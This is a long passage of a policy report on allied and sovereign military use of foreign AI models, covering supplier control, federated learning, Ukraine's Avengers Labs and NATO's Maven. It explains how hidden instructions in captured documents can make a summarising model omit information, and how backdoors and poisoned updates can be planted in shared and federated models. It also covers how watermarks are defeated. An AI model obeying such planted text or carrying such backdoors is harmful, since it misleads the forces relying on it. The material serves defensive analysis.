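A better argument for open weights is that an attacker risks more by tampering with them. A backdoor in a published file stays in every copy, where any researcher might later find it with better tools, and its discovery would ruin the developer's reputation everywhere. With a closed model on a remote server, a supplier under orders could change the answers for one customer for one week and leave that customer nothing to examine. A ministry may therefore be able to check the integrity of a Chinese open-weight model better than that of a closed American one, even if it has more reason to trust the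 American company.

### Inputs designed to deceive

An enemy can exploit a model that nobody has tampered with. Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that mislead a model while looking normal to a person. In an example from Addad and colleagues, a few altered pixels make a model mistake a tank for an ambulance. In the field, an enemy would more likely change the tank itself, perhaps with a painted pattern. Developers can train a model on such examples, filter fine detail out of images before the model processes them, or combine several models. Each method helps somewhat, but training on adversarial examples usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

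Language models have a similar weakness, because they do not reliably separate the text they should work on from the instructions they should obey. If a staff uses a model to summarise captured documents and the enemy has hidden an instruction in one of them to leave a certain unit out, the model may comply. Educated Guesswork (2026), a blog on internet security, holds that nobody knows how to secure AI agents completely against malicious input, which in practice means any input from a third party. The safest course is to limit what an agent can do after it reads such text. An agent that can only write a summary is much less dangerous than one that can also send messages.

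Allies that run the same model share its weaknesses. Suppose three armies watch the same road, and each army's model misses 10 per cent of vehicles. If their errors were independent, all three would miss a given vehicle only 0.1 per cent of the time. If they run the same model on similar images, they tend to miss the same vehicles, and the figure could approach 10 per cent. An enemy who has captured one drone, or downloaded the open-weight model behind it, can test camouflage patterns in private until one works, and then use it against all three.

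Using different models gives less protection than one would expect. Addad and colleagues warn that an attack that succeeds on one model often works on others, even those with a different design, and that backdoors can survive when users adapt a shared base model. Three national models fine-tuned from Qwen could therefore all contain the same backdoor. However, allies that share a model can divide up the testing and warn one another of any fault they find. This helps most if at least one of them keeps a model with a separate origin to compare answers with.

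### How much access does a recipient need?

| What the recipient has | What it can check | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Accuracy, refusals, bias, differences between users, resistance to known attacks | Backdoors outside the tests, and changes by the supplier from one day to the next |
| The weights as well | The file's identity, many simple backdoors, internal warning signs during use | Subtle or context-dependent backdoors, and unknown ingredients |
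| Weights and training records | Sources of data, changes of hands, gaps in the record | Poisoned data that the supplier missed, and false records |

Testers can find most of the demonstrated flaws in Chinese models by examining only the models' answers. Microsoft's scanner requires access to the weights, as does any monitoring of a model's internal signals. Training records help examiners decide where to look first, for example at an unvetted collection of web pages that the supplier used. Britain's AI Security Institute gets early access to some American models, although Washington briefly tried to end this access in 2026, and most allies have no comparable arrangement.

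If a supplier will install only encrypted weights, the two sides could run the recipient's scanner inside the protected hardware and release only its report. Microsoft's scanner might suit this because it only needs to run the model and does no further training. The supplier would have to inspect the scanner first to make sure it could not leak the weights. As far as public sources show, no supplier has offered this to a foreign ministry.

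A recipient has more reason to insist on access to a model when its staff cannot easily check the answers. Programmers can run the code a model writes through ordinary security scanners before anyone uses it, which would catch many of the flaws that CrowdStrike and Booz Allen found, whoever caused them. But an intelligence summary that omits one report looks like a good summary, and the reader can discover the omission only by reading all the reports.

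## Can allies train a model together without sharing their data?

Allies that use the same model are exposed to the same blind spots, but an army that trains a model alone may have too little data to remove them. Military data is scarce because the events that matter are rare, and it varies with climate, equipment and enemy. In Thales' *AI in Defence*, Gabriel Rangoni, a Thales vice-president, gives the example of a mine detector trained only on images from the harbour of Toulon, which would do worse than one trained on many kinds of seabed.

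Ukraine has the best-known collection of battlefield data, which an army at peace cannot collect. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes five million labelled frames, most of them from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system. Software trained on these frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, by the ministry's count, detects 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time.

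Even close allies hesitate to hand over raw recordings because they reveal sensors, places and tactics as well as targets. For satellite images, Rangoni suggests removing the metadata, altering the pictures slightly and lowering the resolution. These changes can make the images less useful for training, so engineers have looked for ways to train a common model while each ally keeps its own data.

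### Thales's eight steps

Addad and colleagues propose a scheme for a producer state, a recipient state and a supplier that works for both.

| Step | What happens | Who sees the data used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier trains a first model on data it owns or may use. | The supplier |
| 2 | The producer state lets the supplier add operational data, except the most sensitive. | The supplier and the producer state |
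| 3 | The supplier's retraining brings the shared model to its best performance. | As in steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | The producer state retrains its own copy on data it will not share. | The producer state |
| 5 | The producer state approves part of its data, and the supplier trains an export version on it. | The supplier and the producer state |
| 6 | The recipient state lets the supplier adapt the export version with the recipient's data. | The supplier and the recipient state |
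| 7 | The recipient state retrains its own copy on data it will not share. | The recipient state |
| 8 | If it wishes, the recipient state lets the supplier use some of its data to improve the producer state's model. | The supplier and the recipient state |

The two states never see each other's data, but the supplier sees everything that either of them shares. This suits a company like Thales but leaves the recipient exposed, because the producer state's law binds the supplier. A recipient that worries about this can skip steps 6 and 8 and do all its retraining alone. It would still benefit from the producer state's data through the export version, but would contribute nothing in return.

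The scheme also creates several versions of the model. When the supplier releases an improved model, each state has to repeat its private retraining on it or do without the improvement. Each state therefore needs to keep its secret dataset, its computers and some trained staff ready for as long as the equipment is in service.

### Training at home

In transfer learning, allies share a base model trained on public or cleaned data, and each fine-tunes a copy on its own secret data. Addad and colleagues recommend exchanging models in an open format such as ONNX, so that an ally can run a model built with different software. Nothing secret leaves any country, but no ally benefits from another's secret data. The French mine detector would still have been trained only on French harbours, plus whatever was in the base model's training data.

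Federated learning goes further. A coordinator sends every ally the same model. Each ally trains its copy on its own data for a while and returns the changed weights, or just the changes, and the coordinator averages them into a new shared model. This is one round, and training takes many. McMahan and colleagues at Google described the usual averaging rule in 2017:

new weights = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

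Here w_k is the set of weights that ally k sends back, n_k is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total number of examples across all allies. Suppose ally A has 60,000 images, B has 30,000 and C has 10,000. Their updates make up 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the average. If one weight comes back as 2.0 from A, 1.0 from B and 4.0 from C, its new value is 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.9.

Hospitals, which also cannot freely pool their records, have tested the method on real data. Sheller and colleagues reported in 2020 that a model trained this way across ten institutions reached 99 per cent of the quality of one trained on all the data in one place. In 2022 Pati and colleagues trained a model the same way on brain scans of 6,314 patients at 71 sites. It outlined the part of a tumour that surgeons can target 33 per cent better than a model trained on public data. Armies will probably get somewhat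 weaker results, because hospitals have similar scanners and little reason to sabotage one another.

Results can be much worse when the participants' data differ sharply. In a 2018 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, accuracy fell by up to 55 per cent when each participant had images of only one category. Giving everyone a shared set equal to 5 per cent of the data raised accuracy by about 30 per cent on one of the test sets. Allies with very different sensors might therefore gain a lot from pooling a few images that aren't sensitive, even if they share no others.

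The traffic is manageable for a model the size used in a drone or sonar. A model with 100 million weights, stored at four bytes each, takes up 400 megabytes, so over 100 rounds each ally would send 40 gigabytes and receive the same amount. With a trillion weights, even at one byte each, each ally would send and receive a terabyte every round. For a large language model, allies would probably train and average only a small add-on file and leave the original weights unchanged.

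Split learning divides the model between allies. One ally runs the early layers on its own machines and sends only the intermediate results to a partner, which runs the remaining layers. This helps when one side has the data and the other has a model it doesn't want to hand over in full. But the intermediate results can reveal the underlying data even if a person can't read them. Pasquini and colleagues showed in 2021 that a dishonest partner running the later layers could steer the training to reconstruct the other side's private examples.

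### Hiding each ally's update

Federated updates can also leak training data. An update records how the training images changed the model, and an attacker can search for images that would have caused the same change. In 2021, Yin and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from updates computed on batches of up to 48 images. Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, tested such attacks under realistic conditions and found them limited, fragile and easy to defend against. An ally that trains on thousands of images before sending an update is in much less danger than the early demonstrations suggested. A defence ministry may still prefer a method that hides its update from the coordinator.

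Pairwise masks do this. Take the weight from the example above, and let each ally first multiply its own value by its share, giving 1.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Each pair of allies then privately agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts:

| | Own share | Mask with A | Mask with B | Mask with C | Sent to the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | | +5.0 | −3.0 | 3.2 |
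| B | 0.3 | −5.0 | | +8.0 | 3.3 |
| C | 0.4 | +3.0 | −8.0 | | −4.6 |

The coordinator adds 3.2, 3.3 and −4.6 and gets 1.9, the correct average, because every mask is added once and subtracted once. It learns nothing else about any ally's number. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that a masked value looks completely random. Each pair of allies generates its billions of masks from one short shared secret.

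If C's connection fails during a round, its masks stay in the total and make it wrong. Bonawitz and colleagues at Google solved this in 2017 by having the participants hold pieces of one another's secrets, so that those still connected can reconstruct the missing masks. With about a thousand participants and a million weights, their method needed 1.73 times the traffic of sending the updates unmasked. Homomorphic encryption is another option, and Addad and colleagues point out that it suits this job better than running a whole model, since the coordinator only has to add up the updates.

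Masks protect less in a small group. Everyone receives the new model, so A can subtract its own 1.2 from the total of 1.9 and learn that B and C together contributed 0.7. If B tells A its number, A can calculate C's. With only two allies, each can always work out the other's update exactly.

### What the masks do not prevent

The finished model can still leak information about its training data, and every ally has a copy. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr measured this in 2019 using small photographs. A participant that saw only the combined model could tell whether a given photograph was in someone's training data about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A coordinator that saw every separate update was right about 79 per cent of the time. Masking the separate updates therefore removes only the smaller part of the attacker's advantage. Addad and colleagues accept that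 encrypting the updates does not stop leaks from the final model, and recommend adding noise during training, the approach behind differential privacy.

Masks worsen a second danger, that an ally may send a poisoned update. C has only a tenth of the images, but it can set the weight in the example to whatever value it likes. Suppose the weight now stands at 2.0 and training by A and B barely moves it, so that together they contribute 1.8. C wants the weight to become 5.0, so it sends 3.2 where an honest contribution would be about 0.2, and the average comes out at 5.0.

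Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020) that an attacker who took part in a single round of federated learning could make a shared image classifier give the attacker's chosen label to every image with a certain feature. In a word-prediction model with 80,000 participants, eight attackers got a backdoor to work half the time, while ordinary data poisoning needed 400 attackers for the same result. An alliance of three states is an easier target than a network of phones, because each ally takes part in every round.

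A coordinator that sees only masked updates cannot measure their size, so it cannot use the obvious defence of rejecting unusually large ones. In 2023, Lycklama and colleagues proposed that each participant attach a cryptographic proof that its update is below a size limit, without revealing the update. The limit slows an attacker but does not stop one who poisons the model a little in every round. Thales sells a joint training system, SaferLearn, with tools meant to rate each participant's contribution and detect poisoning early, but Addad and colleagues give no test results for it.

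The largest contributor also shapes the model, even without bad intent. Suppose a change in the weights cuts A's error rate by one percentage point and raises C's by five. Under the averaging rule, A's gain counts for 0.6 and C's loss for 0.5, so training will tend to accept the change. If A's images come from the desert and C's from the Arctic, C has helped to build a model that works badly in its own country. Because the rule weights contributions by the number of images, 60,000 near-identical frames of one road also outweigh 10,000 pictures of rare vehicles.

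The mathematics allows allies to choose shares other than n_k / n. In 2020, Li and colleagues tested a rule that gives more weight to participants for whom the model works badly. It cut the variance in accuracy between participants by about 45 per cent on average and left average accuracy roughly unchanged. C could also fine-tune the finished model at home, as in the seventh of Thales's steps. Because the shares affect how much influence each ally has over the model, they should be set in the agreement before training starts.

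### Can a watermark prove who contributed?

A participant may want proof that it helped make a model, or that a copy found elsewhere came from the joint project. Watermarking can provide this. The owner can either adjust some of the weights to form a pattern that only a secret key reveals, or train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret input. Addad and colleagues suggest that each ally embed its own mark, and claim that these marks remain detectable after retraining.

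The evidence suggests that a mark placed in a model lasts when users are not trying to remove it. Uchida and colleagues found in 2017 that a mark in the weights survived fine-tuning and the removal of 65 per cent of the weights. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 secret question-and-answer pairs into a model with eight billion parameters without making it worse, and the pairs persisted after further training.

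Determined opponents are much better at defeating watermarks. Lukas and colleagues tested many schemes for image classifiers in 2022 and concluded that none was robust in practice. In a second 2025 paper, Nasery's group defeated almost all of ten recent schemes for language models while keeping the models useful. A watermark will probably expose a careless ally that passes the model to its own industry, but it is weak evidence against a hostile service that stole the model and knows what to look for.

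Allies can watermark a joint model by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret input, but this is technically a backdoor. An ally scanning the model for sabotage might find a partner's watermark and be unable to tell it from an attack. Declaring the watermarks in advance solves this but tells everyone what to erase. The allies could instead lodge sealed descriptions with a third party, which would also prove who embedded a watermark first. Even then, a watermark shows only that an ally took part, not how much its data improved the model.

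### When a partner leaves

A departing ally can stop sending updates at once, but it keeps its last copy of the model, and nobody can verify a promise to delete it. In the example, if C leaves, the shares of A and B rise to 67 and 33 per cent, so A, the largest ally, outvotes B by two to one.

What the model learned from C's images also stays in it. Thales presents unlearning as the way to withdraw a contribution and promises "complete and verifiable removal", which current methods cannot deliver. FedEraser, a method for federated models that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, rebuilds the model from stored updates about four times as fast as retraining from the start. But the coordinator must have kept each ally's separate updates, which masking is meant to prevent, so an alliance has to choose between hiding contributions and being able to remove one quickly.

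A safe alternative is for the allies to save the model at regular intervals and, if one of them leaves, return to the last version from before it joined. This works well if the ally joined late, but if it was there from the beginning, the others have to start again. An agreement can avoid much of this trouble by stating that an ally's contributions stay in the model after it leaves, and that it may use its last copy for its own forces but not pass it on.

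### AUKUS: sharing the data after all

In April 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States tested joint training of AI models at Upavon in southern England, under their AUKUS partnership. In the trial, organised by the British defence laboratory Dstl, drones and ground vehicles from the three countries worked as a swarm to find military targets. Janes (2023) reports that the teams developed joint models, changed them in flight to recognise new targets, and shared both the models and the data. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) adds that the partners ran the exchanged models on one another's drones. According to the US Department of War, the trial was the first time the three countries used jointly developed AI on a coalition surveillance mission.

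Three of the world's closest allies thus chose the simplest option and pooled the recordings. They could do this because the recordings came from a staged exercise with vehicles they had chosen. The trial is good evidence that allied systems can exchange and retrain models quickly, but weak evidence of what the three would do with recordings from a real operation.

### Britain and Ukraine: bringing the model to the data

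Ukraine's data comes from a real war, and its government keeps the data in place and lets others bring their models to it. Resolution No. 310 of 12 March 2026 sets the rules for its platform, Avengers Labs. As Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* explains, users may train and test models but may not extract, copy or pass on the underlying data. Each company's agreement must specify the territory and duration of use, and access is never exclusive. Foreign defence ministries can join by treaty or separate agreement.

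Britain was the first to do so, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed the *Joint Declaration of Intent* in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The declaration covers cooperation between the governments on jointly developed models, alongside work by industry and universities. The two governments promise to respect "the sovereignty of each Party's assets and data", with safeguards on intellectual property and export controls. They will extend the results to other allies only by mutual agreement. The declaration creates no legal obligations, so the enforceable terms are in Ukrainian law and the companies' agreements.

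Those terms are narrower than the "plug and play" access announced in the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to apply in September. They work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. The data is anonymised and delayed to protect soldiers still fighting. LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) adds that each company must first pass Ukrainian export-control procedures. More than 30 Ukrainian companies already train models there, and three of the resulting products are in use at the front.

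Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, relaying The New York Times, reports that Ukraine shares the videos for free but requires companies to license any software they develop with them to the Ukrainian army. A Ukrainian soldier may therefore use a model that a British company improved, though neither country has handed over its recordings or source code.

The arrangement avoids two weaknesses of federated learning. The companies cannot write to the common data, so no partner can poison it, and no partner's update goes into anyone else's model. But a British company must put its own model on Ukraine's platform, so it needs assurance that the operators cannot copy it. The trained model also retains any data it memorised when it leaves the platform. Delaying and anonymising the data reduces this risk, since an enemy who extracted an old frame with no location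 or unit attached would learn little. Ukrainian rules also treat models developed on the platform as military goods, so export controls apply when one is sent abroad.

Where the platform is hosted matters, as it does for any foreign model. Channel 24's *Понад 5 мільйонів бойових відео для навчання ШІ* relays that it runs on encrypted cloud infrastructure outside Ukraine. This keeps it out of reach of most Russian missiles but places Ukraine's most valuable dataset under another state's law.

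If Ukraine ends the arrangement, its partners lose the platform and the new data, which they need because vehicles, camouflage and tactics change quickly. They could keep using the models already trained if the agreements allow it. The clauses that Asters lists as compulsory cover confidentiality, monitoring and disputes, but not who may keep using a trained model after access expires. A company would want that right in writing before building a product on such a model.

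Other allies are following, including Denmark, which has signed a letter of intent with Ukraine on defence AI that includes access to Avengers Labs (Singsit 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*, 19 November). Each new partner will train its models on the same five million frames, which mostly show Russian equipment seen by Ukrainian drones. The Danish and British models may be much better than anything either country could build alone, but they may also fail on the same targets.

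## How do defence ministries and alliances handle foreign models today?

Joint projects such as Ukraine's Avengers Labs are still exceptions. Most armed forces that use foreign AI buy it from a company, and the contract determines who runs the software, who reads its logs, who may update it and who can stop it. Governments announce these purchases but publish few of the terms.

### NATO's Maven Smart System

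NATO's most prominent purchase is the Maven Smart System, from the American software company Palantir. Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radar and human reports into one picture, marks likely targets and suggests responses. NATO's IT agency, NCIA, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, only six months after setting out what it needed, according to its *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The system is for Allied Command Operations, which directs NATO's operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, in Belgium. SHAPE told Janes that the allies had agreed to buy from Palantir alone and that nine NATO countries already used Maven. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that the deal came during disputes with Washington over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance.

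Maven runs on NATO's secret network, with installations at SHAPE and at the joint command in Brunssum in the Netherlands. In late June 2026, while the American order against Anthropic's models was in the news, NATO declared the system fully technically capable. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, this means the system may run on the secret network for exercises and operations, even if some data feeds don't work yet or some staff haven't been trained.

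In October 2026 Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's British and European business, told Reuters that neither Palantir nor the American government could switch Maven off (The Vanguard USA, *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch*, 2026). Customers decide whether Palantir employees help to run the software, and any who do are citizens of the customer country and hold the necessary clearance. It is unclear how the citizenship condition applies to NATO, which has 32 member states.

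The pledge is plausible for software already installed. But Palantir still writes the updates, and the Commerce Department could forbid their delivery with a private letter like the one it sent to Anthropic. The pledge also covers only Palantir's own software, while Maven uses large language models as well. NATO has not disclosed who makes those models, who holds the encryption keys or who can read the logs.

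Mosley was trying to calm new fears. That month SpaceX had slowed its Starlink satellite service in Ukraine. Its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that the American military and ultimately the president decide any limits on Starshield, the version for government users. President Trump replied, "it wasn't me". An ally in that position cannot tell whom to ask to restore its connection.

In November 2025 NATO's IT agency also signed a contract with Google, an American company, for an air-gapped cloud to serve a centre in Poland that studies the lessons of the war in Ukraine. Much as with Maven, the risk is that the system will keep running but slowly go out of date.

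### The F-35 argument of 2025

Palantir's wording repeats an argument Europeans had in March 2025 about the F-35, an American fighter that many allied air forces fly. The United States had just paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, and politicians in Germany and Denmark asked whether Washington could also ground their jets remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office replied that there was no kill switch, and nobody has produced public evidence of one. Joachim Schranzhofer, of the German defence electronics company Hensoldt, thought the rumour had some basis but said it would be simpler to withhold the mission planning system.

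An F-35 depends on mission data, which list the radars and missiles it may meet in a region and how to recognise them. *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds*, a September 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, notes that Australia and Britain produce their mission data in a laboratory in the United States. If Washington closed the laboratory, their jets could still fly, but their threat data would become more outdated every month. Israel negotiated unusually wide rights to add its own systems to its F-35s, so other buyers are dependent partly because of the terms they accepted.

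France has kept similar control over the Rafale fighters it sold to India. Gupta recounts that France withheld the source code of the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare suite, so India needs French permission for any substantial change, including fitting Indian weapons. The user of a closed model in sealed hardware is in much the same position, whereas the user of an open-weight model can make substantial changes without permission.

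This comparison, like the one with navigation satellites, fails over time because models go out of date so quickly. The Lowy Institute warns that Australia could negotiate perfect access to a frontier model and find within six months that a successor had replaced it. Suppliers retire old models and make customers move to newer ones, and only a ministry with an installed copy can refuse.

### Germany declines, Poland buys

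Germany and France have so far declined to use Maven in their own armed forces because they do not want to depend on an American supplier. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the German forces' cyber command, said that letting industry staff see national German datasets was "out of the question". Palantir says customers can operate the software alone, but Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Palantir versichert Europa* that the German forces are doing without it anyway.

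Daum's objection is more about who sees the data than where the technology comes from. In 2025 the German forces' IT company, BWI, ordered an air-gapped Google cloud for its own data centres. Germany's refusal keeps the software away from its national datasets, which is worthwhile, but Germany has no such control over what it shares. German officers at SHAPE work alongside Maven, and intelligence that Berlin gives to the alliance can end up in Maven.

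Refusing a foreign system can also leave a military without an equal replacement. According to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, some government and military officials admit that Europe has no exact equivalent to Palantir in scale and operational experience. France has developed its own service, Arcadia. *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026) describes European defence ministries looking for ways to rely less on the company. Two weeks after that article appeared, Poland signed a contract for Palantir's Maven, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). Poland borders Russia and Belarus, so having a proven system now may well matter more to it than a risk of American interference later.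 RTVI's *НАТО внедрило систему ИИ Palantir для слежения за ВС РФ*, a summary of reporting by The Times, lists Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands among the supporters of NATO's Maven.

### France, Britain, India and Singapore

In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer. It gives all the armed services, and public bodies such as the atomic energy commission, access to Mistral's models and engineers. The models are to run on French-controlled infrastructure. No foreign government can order Mistral to stop serving the French army in the way that Washington stopped Anthropic. However, American investors own part of the company, and the chips that run its models are mostly American designs.

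Britain buys from American companies on a larger scale. In September 2025 its defence ministry signed a £400 million contract with Google for an air-gapped cloud, and a few months later it awarded Palantir about £240 million without a competition. Smaller suppliers get work through framework contracts. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* describes one worth £900 million, under which 26 companies provide AI decision support for the army's targeting programme, ASGARD. The ministry could replace any of these companies fairly easily, but replacing the cloud or the data platform underneath would be much harder.

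India is outside the Western alliances and wants models of its own. In October 2026 the headquarters that coordinates its three armed services signed a five-year agreement with Sarvam, a Bengaluru company. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* reports that Sarvam will build and deploy applications for training, decision support and target acquisition, give all three services the same models, and provide technical support afterwards. The software will run on "sovereign infrastructure", and Sarvam promises that people will keep control of operational decisions. According to Mint's *Sarvam to build defence AI for Indian Armed Forces*, the company says it trained its main 105-billion-parameter model from scratch in India.

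Gupta counts more than 38,000 AI chips in India's national programme, all of them foreign. S. Krishnan, the senior official at the IT ministry, replies in NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI* that the programme never relied on Nvidia alone and also offers AMD chips and Google's TPUs. All three companies are American, so having several suppliers protects India from a shortage at one of them but does little against an American export order. Krishnan does not expect such an order, because the United States regards India as a trusted partner.

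Singapore has used foreign help to build models whose weights it holds itself. Its defence laboratory, DSO, wanted multilingual models that it could run entirely on its own premises, and Mistral says DSO built them from scratch using the company's training tools and advice. Mistral wrote this account to attract customers, and it shows little about how good the models are. But the arrangement leaves DSO much less exposed than a service contract would. After a quarrel with Mistral or France, DSO would lose help with its next model but could keep running the present one.

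| Arrangement | Who built it | Who hosts it | Who holds keys and logs | Who updates it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven at NATO | Palantir; makers of the language models not public | NATO, on its secret network | Not public | Palantir writes updates; approval not public | NATO; Palantir denies that it or Washington can |
| Google cloud for NATO's centre in Poland | Google | An air-gapped site; operator not public | Not public | Google supplies updates; approval not public | Not public |
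| France and Mistral | Mistral | Infrastructure under French control | Not public | Not public | The ministry; Mistral's rights not public |
| Britain and Google | Google | An air-gapped site; operator not public | Not public | Google supplies updates; approval not public | Not public |
| India and Sarvam | Sarvam | "Sovereign infrastructure"; operator not public | Not public | Sarvam gives support; approval not public | Not public |
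| Singapore and Mistral | DSO, with Mistral's help | DSO, on its premises | Probably DSO | DSO | DSO |

Secrecy about keys and logs is understandable, since publishing the details would help an attacker. It also means parliaments and allies have to take a government's word that its AI is sovereign. A ministry could publish the names of those who can stop a system without telling an enemy how to stop it.

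### Markings made for documents

Armed forces control what they share with allies through releasability markings, which limit secret material to citizens of named states. AUSTEO, for example, stands for Australian Eyes Only, and American documents may carry a list such as "REL TO USA, GBR". Authors can mark each paragraph of a report separately, so an official can remove the sensitive paragraphs and send the rest to a partner. A ministry cannot divide a model's weights this way, so it has to release the whole file or none of it.

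Strict marking can produce a model that almost nobody may use. Suppose Australia and Britain jointly train a sonar classifier on Australian recordings marked AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only) and British recordings marked for British eyes only. If the weights inherit both restrictions, only people who hold both nationalities may use them. The two governments would have to agree on a new marking for the classifier before training it, and each would have some say over who can use a model trained on the other's secrets.

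A Lowy Institute commentary raises a deeper problem with a hypothetical case in which years of AUSTEO intelligence go into an Australian version of an American model and make it better at identifying an adversary's submarine. Officials can still control who reads the AUSTEO files, but the marking does not determine who controls the improved ability, which depends on an American base model, Australian data, local servers and the supplier's updates. The commentary, published soon after Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, invited Anthropic to make the country its "second home", expresses doubt that any single object in such an arrangement could count as sovereign.

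A national marking such as AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only) gives Australia less control over a model's abilities when the supplier keeps control of the base model. If Australia holds the complete weights, it can mark them AUSTEO, lock them away and control the ability much as it controls a document. If training on secret data instead produces a small add-on file, Australia can keep that file to itself, but the file works only with the exact base model it was made for. When the supplier retires that base model, the add-on becomes useless, even if nobody has stolen or copied it. Australia would then need the original recordings, the staff and the supplier's cooperation to train a new one. A right to keep the base model is therefore worth more to Australia than a stricter marking on its own contribution.

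AUSTEO also complicates maintenance. American engineers are not allowed to see the add-on or the recordings, so they cannot investigate a fault that appears only when both are present. Australia needs its own engineers who understand the American model, or a secondment agreement that gives a few named Americans access.

### Five states, one model

The problem is at its worst in a coalition headquarters. Suppose officers from five states, A to E, use one model to follow an enemy brigade. The model leaves its weights unchanged and looks up reports, and four reports bear on the brigade:

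| Report | Which officers may read it |
|---|---|
| A's radio intercept: the brigade has orders to cross a river tonight | A, B |
| B's satellite image: bridging equipment near the river | A, B, C |
| C's drone video: vehicles on a road | A, B, C, D, E |
| D's report from an agent: the crossing is a feint | A, D |

A summary of all four reports would be the most useful answer, but only A's officers may read it. A summary that everyone may read would mention only vehicles on a road. If the model answers each officer from the reports that officer may see, B's staff will prepare for a crossing and D's will not expect a real one, though all five will think they are looking at the same picture.

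Coalitions had to control what each partner sees long before AI. Their staffs rely on release officers, who know what each partner may see and write shorter versions of reports for wider circulation. A model can draft those versions quickly. But an officer who notices that one partner is about to act on incomplete information can telephone the partner that supplied the missing part and ask permission to pass on the warning. A system that only filters documents gives the first partner a fluent answer with no hint that something is missing. It could add a notice that other reports exist, but this would reveal that a partner is withholding something, which may itself be secret.

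The filter has to run before the model reads anything. If the model reads all four reports and is instructed to withhold the agent's report from B, a clever question may get the model to reveal it. Saved conversations need the same care, as does the shared log, which would show all five states' worries to whoever administers the machines. Vice Admiral Morley, a NATO officer, told Janes that the alliance needed to be careful about "pouring data in and pulling data out" of Maven.

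Training models on the reports would be worse than letting one general model look them up. Five states can form 31 groups, from one state alone to all five, and each group may have a different set of reports that all its members can read. A headquarters could therefore need 31 trained models to cover every possible team. With lookup, enforcing the markings is fairly simple for NATO SECRET material, which cleared staff of any member state may read if their work requires it. It is harder for national reports that a government has shared with some allies and withheld from others.

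### Models as replaceable parts

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes a design in which a state can use foreign models without handing over control of its decisions. It starts with five ways in which a supplier can influence a military, none of which requires bad intent:

- building refusals and limits into the model;
- changing the model or its safeguards in an update;
- withdrawing access, delaying it or raising the price;
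- knowing more than the user about why the system refused or left something out;
- shaping habits, as staff come to expect only what the product does well.

The remedy is to put the model inside a structure that the state owns. Take an analyst who wants to know whether trucks in a drone video belong to an artillery unit. The request would pass through six layers:

1. The input layer records where the video came from and how reliable the source is.
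2. One or more models, from any supplier, give an assessment in a fixed format.
3. The orchestration layer, which the state controls, chooses the model, checks its stated confidence, and turns to another model if the first is unavailable.
4. The constraint layer applies the military's own rules, for instance that a person must review any assessment near a hospital.
5. The authorisation layer makes sure that nobody can strike on the strength of the assessment alone.
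6. The audit layer records the model, its version, the question, the rules that applied and what people did, so that the military can investigate later or return to an earlier version.

The military can replace the model in the second layer. For allies, the paper suggests common rules for provenance, logs and human approval, while leaving each state free to choose its own model. In the five-state headquarters, A and D could then keep their own models and exchange assessments with markings attached.

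The paper describes its argument as conceptual and reports no experiment. It also withholds, as trade secrets, the workings of the system it is based on, so outsiders cannot test that system. Its most useful contribution is to have buyers ask whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws or fails certification.

The paper's threat model concentrates on the companies that supply models, and NATO's purchase of Maven shows a weakness in that focus. Maven is largely an orchestration layer that connects data, models and staff procedures. SHAPE can add new models to it and perhaps replace old ones, but an American company wrote this layer, which the paper says the state should own. NATO could replace a language model inside Maven far more easily than Maven itself.

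### What changes when the model changes

Replacing a model can let more errors through, even in a state-owned structure. Suppose the military's confidence check in the third layer passes assessments without extra review if the model reports at least 90 per cent confidence, and that 600 assessments a day pass with either model. If 95 per cent of those are correct with the old model, 30 errors get through each day. If the new model is more overconfident and only 85 per cent are correct, 90 errors get through each day, although the state's part of the system has not changed.

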